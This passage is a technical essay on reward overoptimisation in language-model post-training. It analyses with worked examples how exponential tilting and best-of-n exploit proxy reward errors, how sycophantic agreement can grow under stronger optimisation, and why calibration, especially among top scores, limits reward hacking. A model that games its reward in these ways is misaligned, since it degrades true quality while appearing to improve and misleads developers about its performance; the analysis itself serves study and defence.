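where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among outputs with the trait, m₀ is the average among outputs without it, and Z is the usual normalising constant. The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. At high temperatures exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so it is enough to compare the two groups' average rewards. At low temperatures a few very high scores can dominate an average of exponentials, and the comparison can reverse.

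Suppose half of the reference policy's answers correct the user and all score 0.6. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of these score 0.4 while 5% score 0.9. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.425, so mild training at β = 0.2 reduces agreement from 50% to 36%. But stronger training increases it, to 53% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 0.05. A developer who tested only β = 0.2 would wrongly conclude that stronger training also reduces agreement.

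A reference policy that hardly ever shows the trait is almost immune only if the difference in weights is moderate. Shapira and colleagues infer this immunity from the factor p(1 − p), but a large enough difference in weights overcomes it. If p = 0.001 and agreeing answers weigh 10,000 times as much as the rest on average, the trained policy agrees 91% of the time. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.92 is enough to produce that ratio.

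### Errors that average zero

Errors with no systematic direction can still shift the trained distribution, because overscoring and underscoring that cancel in the reward don't cancel in its exponential. Suppose the proxy scores one of two equally good and equally common outputs 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low. At β = 0.1, these errors multiply the outputs' weights by about 20 and 0.05, so the pair's combined weight is about ten times what it would be without errors.

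For a large group of outputs whose errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, multiplying the curve by exp(e/β) and completing the square gives

exp(−e²/2σ²) × exp(e/β) = exp(−(e − σ²/β)²/2σ²) × exp(σ²/2β²)

The last factor is the group's average gain in weight. The rest is the original bell curve moved up by σ²/β, so the average error among the group's outputs rises from zero before training to σ²/β under the tilted posterior.

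If σ were the same for all kinds of output, every group would gain by the same factor, which would cancel like an offset. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) assumes that the variance differs by prompt and output, which is more realistic because a reward model is usually more accurate on some subjects than others. Probability then shifts from groups that the reward model scores accurately to groups that it scores poorly.

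Suppose half of the reference policy's outputs have a true reward of 0.8 and errors with σ = 0.1, while the other half have a true reward of 0.5 and errors with σ = 0.3. The average true reward before training is 0.65. Training at β = 0.27 raises it to 0.69, because the better group's higher reward outweighs the worse group's larger errors. At β = 0.1, errors multiply the better group's weight by 1.65 and the worse group's by 90. The worse group then gets 73% of the probability, and the average true reward falls from 0.65 to 0.58.

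This requires each output's error to be the same every time it is scored. If a human judge scored the same output slightly differently each time, the differences would average out over training, because the objective depends on an output's expected score. Errors don't average out when a reward model gives the same output the same wrong score every time. The formula also requires enough outputs for very large errors to occur. With σ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the typical output in the tilted group has an error of 0.9, or three standard deviations, and about one output in 740 exceeds that before tilting. With β = 0.02, the typical error would have to be fifteen standard deviations, and in practice the tilt would concentrate on whichever output had the largest combined score.

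The average size of the error therefore predicts the damage less well as optimisation gets stronger. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) accounts for this by measuring error as a weighted average of squared errors. With no optimisation, this equals the ordinary mean squared error, and as optimisation strength grows without limit, it rises towards the largest squared error.

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact result for the simplest case, where the true and proxy rewards are jointly Gaussian over the reference policy's outputs. The paper's experiments steer image and molecule generators, but the result holds for any exponential tilt. The KL divergence between the right target and the wrong one is σ²/(2β²) in either direction, where σ² is the variance of the error and β is the temperature. This equals the KL divergence from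 the reference policy to the right target, multiplied by σ² divided by the variance of the true reward. So if the error has a tenth of the true reward's variance, the divergence between the two targets is a tenth of the divergence from the reference policy to the right target, at every temperature.

Even at a tenth, the miss can be large, because both divergences grow as 1/β². With σ = 0.1, it is 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. The Gaussian case is also more favourable than most. Its average true reward changes by Cov(R, r)/β, so if the proxy and true reward are positively correlated, the average true reward keeps rising as optimisation gets stronger, with no turning point. The two groups above do produce a turning point because a mixture of well-judged and poorly judged outputs is not jointly Gaussian.

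Since J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_R) when J uses the true reward, the loss from training on the wrong reward is exactly β KL(π_r ‖ π_R). In the Gaussian case, this is σ²/(2β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* proves that, for any error, the loss is at most the variance of the error times a *coverage factor*, divided by 2β. One can measure the variance on any set of outputs that covers everything the reference policy might produce. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy between π_r and π_R to its probability in that set.

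The paper's example shows why the second factor matters. The reference policy nearly always gives a good output with true reward 0, and with small probability ε it gives one of several bad outputs with true reward −1. The proxy scores the good output correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score γ. On samples from the reference policy, the mean squared error is only ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.5 that is about 0.002, but bad outputs make up 13% of the target at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05 the coverage factor is about 957, and the bound allows a loss of 21.5 when the actual loss is 1.3. The bound is therefore much better for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the size of the loss.

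### One wrong score among three answers

A single error can produce a full overoptimisation curve. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the proxy scores A and C correctly but overscores B by 0.6, giving it 1.1.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | True reward if all scores were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
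| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The true reward peaks at 0.58 near β = 0.22 and then falls towards 0.50, B's true reward, as β approaches zero.

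The true reward rises at first because most of the reference policy's outputs are A, and the proxy correctly ranks A below B and C. Moving probability from A to either one is an improvement, even if too much of it goes to B. By β = 0.2, A has less than 1% of the probability. From then on, the tilt can only move probability between B and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

This reasoning works for any reward. Lowering the temperature slightly is the same as giving the current policy a further weak tilt, so the rule for weak optimisation applies afresh at each temperature:

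rate of change of average R, as 1/β increases = Cov(R, r)

with the covariance taken over the outputs of the current tilted posterior. The true reward rises while better outputs tend to score higher *among the outputs the policy now produces*. Training changes which outputs those are. In the example the covariance is 0.16 under the reference policy and becomes negative once A has nearly gone.

At β = 1, training on the wrong reward gives a higher true reward than training on the correct one (0.41 against 0.38), because overscoring B draws extra probability away from A. But it also doubles the policy's KL divergence from the reference (0.14 instead of 0.07), so the correct reward still gives a higher value on the full objective (0.31 against 0.27). A short training run that improves the model is therefore weak evidence that its reward is accurate.

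The size of the error determines where the curve ends. If the proxy overscored B by only 0.4, C would keep the top score and the true reward would eventually approach 1. But B would still have 52% of the probability at β = 0.1, because the error would reduce C's lead over B from 0.5 to 0.1.

### True quality and a spurious feature

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans, describes an imperfect reward as a mixture:

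r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the output's true acceptability, the number α between 0 and 1 measures how well the reward matches it, and s is a spurious feature, something the preference data reward although it has no intrinsic connection with acceptability in deployment. Gans then asks what the tilt does to outputs of a given true quality. Their combined weight changes by the factor

exp(αq/β) × m(q), where m(q) is the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among outputs of quality q

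The first term favours quality, but at a temperature of β/α instead of β. He calls the second an extra tilt factor, and its effect depends on how the spurious feature is distributed at each level of quality. If s is unrelated to q, m(q) is the same at every level and cancels, so the only effect is a weaker push towards quality. If poor outputs have higher values of s, m(q) pushes towards lower quality. Because m(q) averages exponentials, a few poor outputs with extreme values of s are enough to cause this at low β, even when most poor outputs have none of the feature.

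His numerical example has three outputs and α = 0.6.

| Output | Reference probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The average acceptability under the reference policy is 0.743. Reward is positively correlated with acceptability under that policy because the third output is so rare that the first two determine the correlation. But the third output has the highest reward, so as β approaches zero, the trained policy approaches always producing it, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

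Gans proves that acceptability must fall below its starting value at some temperature β, but does not calculate how it changes before then. In this example, acceptability is 0.82 at β = 0.1, peaks at 0.86 near β = 0.035, and falls below the reference policy's value only when β is below about 0.008. The decline starts only at low β because the bad third output's reward is just 0.02 higher than the first's and its prior is much smaller. At GX-Chen and colleagues' typical value of β = 0.001, the third output has almost all the probability.

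### Five outputs and two faulty proxies

In both examples so far, results improve before they get worse. Wahi shows that whether this happens depends on where the error lies. His study compares two proxies with different faults, computing everything exactly for five outputs without training a language model.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
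| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A scores two rare outputs, d and e, too high. Proxy B scores four outputs correctly or nearly correctly but gives 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and the most common. The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.31.

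Under proxy A, the tilted posterior's true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. Best-of-n follows a similar pattern, reaching 0.68 with eight draws, falling to 0.29 with a hundred, and approaching 0.10 as output e appears in nearly every set of draws. Under proxy B, the true reward declines from the start with both methods. The covariance rule predicts this difference, because proxy A's covariance with the true reward over the reference policy's outputs is 0.10 and proxy B's is −0.03.

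True reward can also change direction more than once as the proxy's influence grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. All the examples above fit, but the claim needs some condition on how the true reward varies with the proxy. Consider four outputs with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and prior weights proportional to 1, e⁻², e⁻⁸ and e⁻¹⁸. The average true reward starts at 0.12, rises to 0.79 at β = 1/4, falls to 0.21 at β = 1/8 and rises again to 0.88 at β = 1/12, so stopping at the first peak would miss the best policy.

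Wahi also tests a restricted optimiser as a rough stand-in for rewriting a prompt. It can only shift probability along one fixed feature of the outputs, and only up to a limit. With proxy A, the restriction prevents it from concentrating on output e, and it finishes with a true reward of 0.60. With proxy B it finishes at 0.04, because even a limited optimiser can easily exploit an error in something the model already does half the time.

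For the same reason, limiting the distance from the reference policy gives only partial protection. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the errors lie in a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2). In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, this limit is 0.42 and the actual change is 0.35. But a policy with a smaller KL divergence can still have a larger average error. In a case Wahi gives, three outputs are equally common and equally worthless, but the proxy scores one of them 1 and the others 0. A policy that makes the overscored output less likely, with a KL divergence of 0.28, has a smaller average error than one that makes it more likely, with a KL divergence of 0.013.

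Proxy B, which does harm from the start, is also much easier to catch. Its ECE on outputs from the reference policy is 0.46, so a modest sample of labelled outputs would reveal the error. Proxy A's ECE is 0.05, and its average score of 0.30 almost equals the average true reward of 0.31. Output e, which proxy A overscores by 0.9, appears once in 200 samples.

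## Is a calibrated reward safe to optimise?

Both of Wahi's proxies had large errors on a few outputs, and those errors determined the result of strong optimisation. If, for each prompt, the average true reward of outputs with a given score equals that score, the tilted posterior is safe at any temperature. Real training can break each of the proof's assumptions.

### The favourable case

Fix a prompt and sort the reference policy's outputs into groups with the same proxy score. Suppose the reward is calibrated, so E[R | r = s] = s in each group. The tilt multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r/β)/Z. Two outputs with the same score get the same factor, so the tilt makes some groups more common and others rarer but leaves the mix of outputs inside each group alone. The group with score s still has an average true reward of s. If P_β(s) is that group's total probability after the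 tilt, then

average true reward = Σ P_β(s) E[R | r = s] = Σ P_β(s) s = average proxy reward

This is true at every β, even if individual scores are wrong. As β falls, the average proxy reward rises towards the highest score, and the average true reward rises with it. The argument also applies without exponential weighting. For example, best-of-n selects on the score alone if it breaks ties at random, so with a calibrated reward its average score accurately forecasts its average true reward.

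Ruling out overoptimisation takes less than calibration. Let g(s) = E[R | r = s] be any calibration curve. As 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at the rate Cov(R, r), and because all outputs in a group share one score, this equals Cov(g(r), r). Now draw two outputs independently from the current tilted posterior and call their scores r and r′. A standard identity gives

Cov(g(r), r) = ½ E[(g(r) − g(r′))(r − r′)]

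If g never decreases, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative. The tilt doesn't change g, so the same argument works at every temperature and the true reward never falls. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching result for best-of-n.

Tilting can therefore cause overoptimisation only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. In the example with answers A, B and C, the average true reward is 1 at a score of 1 but only 0.5 at a score of 1.1. The curve also falls in the example with two groups of outputs, one scored accurately and one poorly. Outputs that score 0.8 have an average true reward of 0.75, while those that score 1.2 average 0.50, because nearly all the outputs that score 1.2 belong to the poorly scored group.

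Gui and colleagues show that independent Gaussian errors with constant variance σ² never cause such a fall, because the slope of the curve at score s is Var(R | r = s)/σ², which cannot be negative. The curve can fall when the size of the error depends on the true reward. If errors are largest for the worst outputs, the highest scores come mostly from bad outputs with large positive errors, and best-of-n can do worse than random selection.

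A non-decreasing curve also gives less protection than full calibration if training changes the policy differently from the tilt. Suppose outputs with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have average true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy whose outputs all score 0.5 has an average true reward of 0.9. If 60% of its outputs instead score 1 and the rest score 0, the average proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 but the average true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The tilt would never make that change, because it always raises the odds of a higher score relative to a lower one. A restricted optimiser might make it, such as the one in Wahi's study, which can shift probability along only one feature. With a fully calibrated reward, a higher average proxy reward would mean a higher average true reward under either kind of training, as long as the mix of outputs at each score stayed the same.

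### The optimiser's curse

A well-known result in decision analysis seems to contradict the proof. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

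Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that does not assume a particular distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

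The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, they originally gave the expected disappointment as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

Distinguishing unbiased estimates from calibrated ones resolves the contradiction with the proof. An estimate is unbiased if the average score of options with a given true value equals that value (E[r | R] = R). It is calibrated if the average true value of options with a given score equals that score (E[R | r] = r). Choosing by score selects on r, so only calibration protects against disappointment.

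Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and each score is the true value plus independent standard normal noise. The scores are unbiased, but half of their variance is noise, so an option with score r has an average true value of r/2. The highest-scoring of 100 options has, on average, a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. Halving all the scores calibrates them, so the top option's score then matches its true value on average. But the same option still ranks first, and halving the scores has the same effect on the tilted posterior as doubling β.

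Moving noisy estimates towards the average in this way is called *shrinkage*. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. If true values are standard normal and a score has noise variance v, the expected true value is r/(1 + v):

| Score | Noise variance | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

The option with the lower score is better by a full unit. Someone who sees only the scores can't correct for this. If the two noise levels are equally common, options with a score of 3 are worth 0.81 on average and options with a score of 2 are worth 0.85. Replacing the scores with these averages gives a calibrated reward, but it assigns the same value to a precise 2 and a noisy 2, which are worth 1.6 and 0.4.

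Ben-Haim objects that shrinkage requires someone to supply the distributions of true values and noise. One answer is a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach, as did the blogger and a colleague in an article a year later.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tried something similar on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang estimated the noise from the versions' answers to individual questions, then subtracted it from the spread of their scores to find how much the versions really differed. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage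 over the average candidate was 5.0 points too high. Shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6 points.

Shrinkage helped much less with the decisions. Over whole runs, rules that used shrinkage to decide whether to accept the winner did no better than accepting every measured improvement. In Hu and Tang's model, all four versions have equally noisy scores, so shrinkage never changes which one comes first. It can only lead the loop to reject the winner and keep the old instructions. The loops also reused the same questions in every round, which the model doesn't cover.

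### Calibration on average over prompts

The proof requires calibration within each prompt, but developers usually measure calibration on a pool of outputs from many prompts. The pooled calibration curve can be perfect even if the reward ranks worse outputs above better ones on every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and every output scores either 0.6 or 0.4.

| Prompt | Share of outputs with score 0.6 | Their true reward | Share with score 0.4 | Their true reward |
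|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.65 | 10% | 0.85 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.15 | 90% | 0.35 |

Across both kinds of prompt, outputs that score 0.6 have an average true reward of 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6, and outputs that score 0.4 average 0.4, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But on each prompt, the outputs that score 0.4 have a true reward 0.2 higher than those that score 0.6. Before training, the average proxy reward and the average true reward are both 0.50. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only outputs that score 0.6, and the average true reward falls to 0.40.

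The pooled curve rises because the reward is higher on easy prompts, which doesn't help in selecting between answers to the same prompt. A reward model that gives higher scores on easy questions, but also adds a small bonus for an overconfident style, would produce this pattern.

### Movement among outputs with equal scores

The proof also assumes that the mix of outputs at each score stays fixed. The tilted posterior keeps this mix fixed, but training a neural network may change it. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 to every answer to a prompt. Half of the answers are short, and 80% of these are correct. The other half are long, and 20% of these are correct. The reward is calibrated because half of all answers are correct. If the policy drifts towards long answers, the proxy reward stays at 0.5 while the true reward falls towards 0.2.

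Such a drift is plausible because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If long answers score higher on other prompts, training may make answers longer here too. The reward does not prevent this. The KL penalty discourages it, but at β = 0.1 a small gain on other prompts could outweigh the penalty for dropping the short answers.

### Outputs unlike those used for calibration

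Even when a developer calibrates the reward within prompts, the calibration is based on a finite set of labelled outputs, sometimes written by a different model. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) argues that overoptimisation occurs because the reward model learns from limited data and training moves the policy towards outputs on which the reward model's predictions are poor.

Relevant labels quickly become scarcer as β falls. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses the χ² divergence to measure how well the reference policy covers the tilted posterior. This divergence is the average of (π_β/π₀)² over the reference policy's outputs, minus 1. By a standard approximation, m labelled outputs from the reference policy are as informative about the tilted posterior as m/(1 + χ²) outputs drawn from it directly. If a prompt's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation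 of 0.3, then 1 + χ² is exp(0.09/β²). In that case, 10,000 labelled outputs are as informative as about 1,050 direct draws when β = 0.2, and about one when β = 0.1.

A calibration error that is negligible on the reference policy's outputs can therefore become serious under another policy. Output e in Wahi's example adds only 0.0045 to proxy A's average error under the reference policy, but adds 0.9 under a policy that always produces it.

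### A calibrated model that promises false gains

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case in which several of these problems occur together. It studies decisions about people, such as which city a refugee should move to. A *covariate* x describes the person and a *treatment* t is the decision, so x corresponds to a prompt and t to an output.

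The covariate x follows a standard normal distribution, and the treatment t is either 0 or 1. The expected outcome is bx under both treatments, for some positive number b, so no policy can beat any other. In the past, nearly everyone received treatment 1. The predictive model has one coefficient for x and another for the product of x and t. With so few people on treatment 0, the two coefficients are hard to tell apart from the data. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, divides b about equally between them. The model then correctly predicts bx for treatment 1 but wrongly predicts bx/2 for treatment 0.

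For anyone with a negative x, bx/2 is higher than bx. A policy that follows the model therefore assigns treatment 0 to all these people. The model predicts an average gain of b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but the real gain is zero. Fitting a second model on fresh data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the penalty would divide b the same way.

Bastani and colleagues call this model well calibrated, which is fair for past cases as a whole. If b = 1 and 1% of people received treatment 0, the average outcome at every predicted value is within 0.01 of the prediction. But the proof requires calibration for each value of x, which this model lacks. The example is therefore consistent with the proof, but it shows how easily a model could pass a calibration test on pooled cases and still mislead an optimiser.

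Another example from Bastani and colleagues is weaker evidence about calibration. The treatment is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome rises steadily to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops to zero at t = 1. A straight line fitted to these outcomes has a mean squared error of only 0.003, but its highest prediction, 0.995, is at t = 1, where the true outcome is zero. They describe this model as well calibrated too. Strictly, it isn't, because its calibration curve falls from 1 to 0 over the top 1% of predictions. The example does confirm that a model with a small average error can give its highest prediction to a treatment whose true outcome is zero.

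Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee resettlement with 33,000 people in the training data and 43 locations, choosing the employment chances so that no reassignment could raise the overall employment rate. A published method based on boosted decision trees predicted gains of about 60%. An alternative estimate used only the people whose actual location matched the proposed one, weighted by how unlikely that match had been. It was unbiased but too noisy to be useful, for the same reason that 10,000 labelled outputs can be only as informative as one. The researchers stress that real matching programmes may still work, but they object to how the benefit is estimated.

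### Multicalibration

A natural response is to require calibration in many subgroups at once, which is called *multicalibration*. For a chosen collection of groups, it requires

E[R | r = s, y in G] = s for every score s and every group G

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) traces the idea to research on algorithmic fairness. For a reward model, the groups could be short and long answers, code and prose, or easy and hard prompts. In the example with short and long answers, scoring everything 0.5 would no longer be acceptable, because the short answers are worth 0.8 and the long ones 0.2.

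An identity shows what this achieves. For any policy π whose outputs the reference policy could also produce,

average R under π − average r under π = average of (π(y)/π₀(y)) × (R(y) − r(y)) under π₀

The ratio π/π₀ is the factor by which training has changed each output's probability. If the ratio depends only on the score, as in the favourable case, ordinary calibration within the prompt makes the right-hand side zero. If training also favours some groups over others, multicalibration still makes the right-hand side zero, as long as the groups don't overlap and training doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs that share a group and a score.

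The protection covers only the groups that someone chose to include. Suppose every answer scores 0.5, but the true reward is 0.8 for short code answers and long maths answers, and 0.2 for long code answers and short maths answers. If all four kinds are equally common, the score is calibrated for short answers, long answers, code and maths. A policy that writes only long code and short maths still scores 0.5, but its true reward is 0.2. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) describes the general guarantee that, given a set of loss functions and a set of decision rules, one can construct tests that protect decisions within those sets. In post-training, the relevant decision rule is the trained policy, and its ratio to the reference policy is unknown until training ends.

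One could instead require accurate forecasts only for the policy that optimisation selects. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes this condition, *decision calibration*, as the ability to correctly estimate the expected reward of one's own best policy. It would rule out the false gain of 0.2b. But an accurate forecast for the chosen policy doesn't make it the right choice, because the forecasts for the alternatives might be too low. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) therefore uses a stronger condition, which requires correct forecasts for every available action, whichever one the decision maker takes. Both conditions are circular when applied to a reward, because correcting the reward changes which policy training selects, and the developer must then check the new policy too. This is one reason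 to retrain the reward on new outputs as training proceeds.

Multicalibration also takes a lot of data. With 100 labels, an observed success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Forty separate groups with ten score levels each would need 40,000 labels to reach the same precision at every level. Using fewer score levels gives each level more labels, but it forces outputs of different quality to share a score. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) identifies this tension between calibration and accuracy within groups, and proves a lower limit on the error that methods combining the two can achieve.

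Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) combines *multiaccuracy*, which requires errors to average zero in each group, with *threshold calibration*, which tests the errors above and below cut-offs in the score. Together, these conditions give guarantees for many loss functions at once. The tilt's weights increase with the score, so if errors average zero above every cut-off within a prompt, the tilted posterior's average true reward equals its average proxy reward.

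Calibration within each prompt remains the hardest requirement to meet. Checking it would take several labelled outputs for every prompt, and a model in use receives prompts that have no labelled outputs. Developers can check calibration for types of prompt, such as algebra problems or requests for medical advice, but they then have to assume that the reward doesn't make opposite errors on different prompts of the same type.

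## Why do errors among the highest scores matter most?

Checking calibration at every score takes more labels than most developers can afford. Strong optimisation selects outputs from a small part of the score range, at the top, so labels there are more useful than labels elsewhere. *Tail calibration* means calibration among only the very highest-scoring outputs.

### How best-of-n uses the scores

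An output's rank is the share of the reference policy's outputs for the same prompt that score below it. Best-of-n returns an output ranked above u unless all n draws rank below u, so the probability of returning one is 1 − uⁿ. With 64 draws, the returned output comes from the top 1% of outputs 47% of the time.

The usual measures of a reward model average over all outputs or all pairs of outputs, so the top 1% hardly affects them. Suppose each output's score equals its rank. Its true reward equals its score too, except that the top 1% of outputs are worthless. This reward places the better of two outputs higher 98% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01. Both figures look excellent, yet best-of-n eventually fails:

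| Number of draws n | 1 | 4 | 9 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 47% | 92% |
| Average true reward | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

The tilted posterior has the same weakness. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top 1% of outputs get 10% of the probability at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 0.01 and almost all of it at β = 0.001. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that, for such scores, best-of-n with a suitably randomised n is nearly identical to the tilted posterior. At the same average proxy reward, best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 higher.

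### The calibration curve by rank

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u. An output at rank u wins if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. The average true reward of best-of-n is therefore

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues build on this identity, which they credit to earlier work. It assumes that no two outputs tie.

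They then work out what one more draw adds. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the best so far. For any rank u, the probability that the best so far lies below u and the new draw lies above it is uⁿ(1 − u), so

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in the calibration curve at rank u. The weights are never negative, so best-of-n, like the tilted posterior, can decline only if the curve turns down somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1). After 64 draws, the value of another one depends mostly on the slope of the curve near the 98.5th percentile.

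Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) cannot have more turning points than the calibration curve, Q(u). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* claims that true reward has at most one turning point, but omits a condition that this result supplies. For best-of-n, the claim holds if Q(u) has at most one turning point. If Q(u) rises and then falls, a developer can stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps. But a curve averaged over many prompts may turn several times, because easy and hard prompts can peak at different ranks.

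Tail calibration in this sense doesn't require a score of 0.9 to mean 90% correct, because best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores. Gui and colleagues measure it by the *tail excess*, the average true reward of the top-ranked outputs minus the average for all outputs to the same prompts. A negative value means that the top outputs are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. True reward can still fall among the highest scores when the value is positive. For example, suppose 50% of all outputs are correct, and the share rises to 90% at the 95th percentile of scores but drops to 60% at the very top. The tail excess is then positive, but a large n does worse than a moderate one.

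### Which errors make the curve turn down?

The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Gui and colleagues begin with a true reward that has upper and lower limits, and a proxy equal to the true reward plus an independent random error.

In the simplest case, half of the outputs are correct, with true reward 1, and half are incorrect, with true reward 0. An output with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is incorrect. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the error. The table gives the chance that it is correct when the error follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, or a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

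| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If errors are Gaussian, an error of s becomes less likely relative to an error of s − 1 as s grows, so a higher score is always better evidence that an output is correct. Best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, but slowly, because the top score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n.

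The Laplace density falls by the same factor with every unit of error, so a score of 100 is no better evidence of a high true reward than a score of 2. The average true reward from best-of-n therefore levels off as n grows. If the Laplace errors have scale b, it levels off at the average true reward that the tilted posterior would reach at β = b with a perfectly correct reward.

With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. The highest scores then carry almost no information about quality, and as n grows, the average true reward returns to the base rate, here 50%. So if any n beats random choice, some finite n is best. In this two-valued example, Gui and colleagues find that the best n is 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five.

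Even if only a tiny share of outputs have heavy-tailed errors, they eventually cause the same return to the base rate. If one output in a million had such an error, a test with a few hundred draws would almost never reveal it. Gui and colleagues conclude that no test with a finite number of draws can prove that best-of-n will keep improving with more draws than were tested.

All three results require the error to be independent of the true reward. If errors are Gaussian but their spread varies with quality, then as selection gets stronger, the average true reward approaches that of the quality level with the widest spread, provided there is a single such level. For example, suppose correct outputs have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while incorrect outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both are equally common, an output that scores 2 has a 67% chance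 of being correct, but one that scores 3 has only a 6% chance. Best-of-n with enough draws therefore does worse than random choice, even though the proxy scores a correct output above an incorrect one 81% of the time.

Simulations by Gui and colleagues show how soon these effects appear. They combined nine kinds of error, three distributions of true reward and six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward, and simulated up to 512 draws for each of the 162 combinations. The main 54 combinations used an evenly spread true reward. Under best-of-n, true reward declined in 24 of them, which were all those with Student's t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

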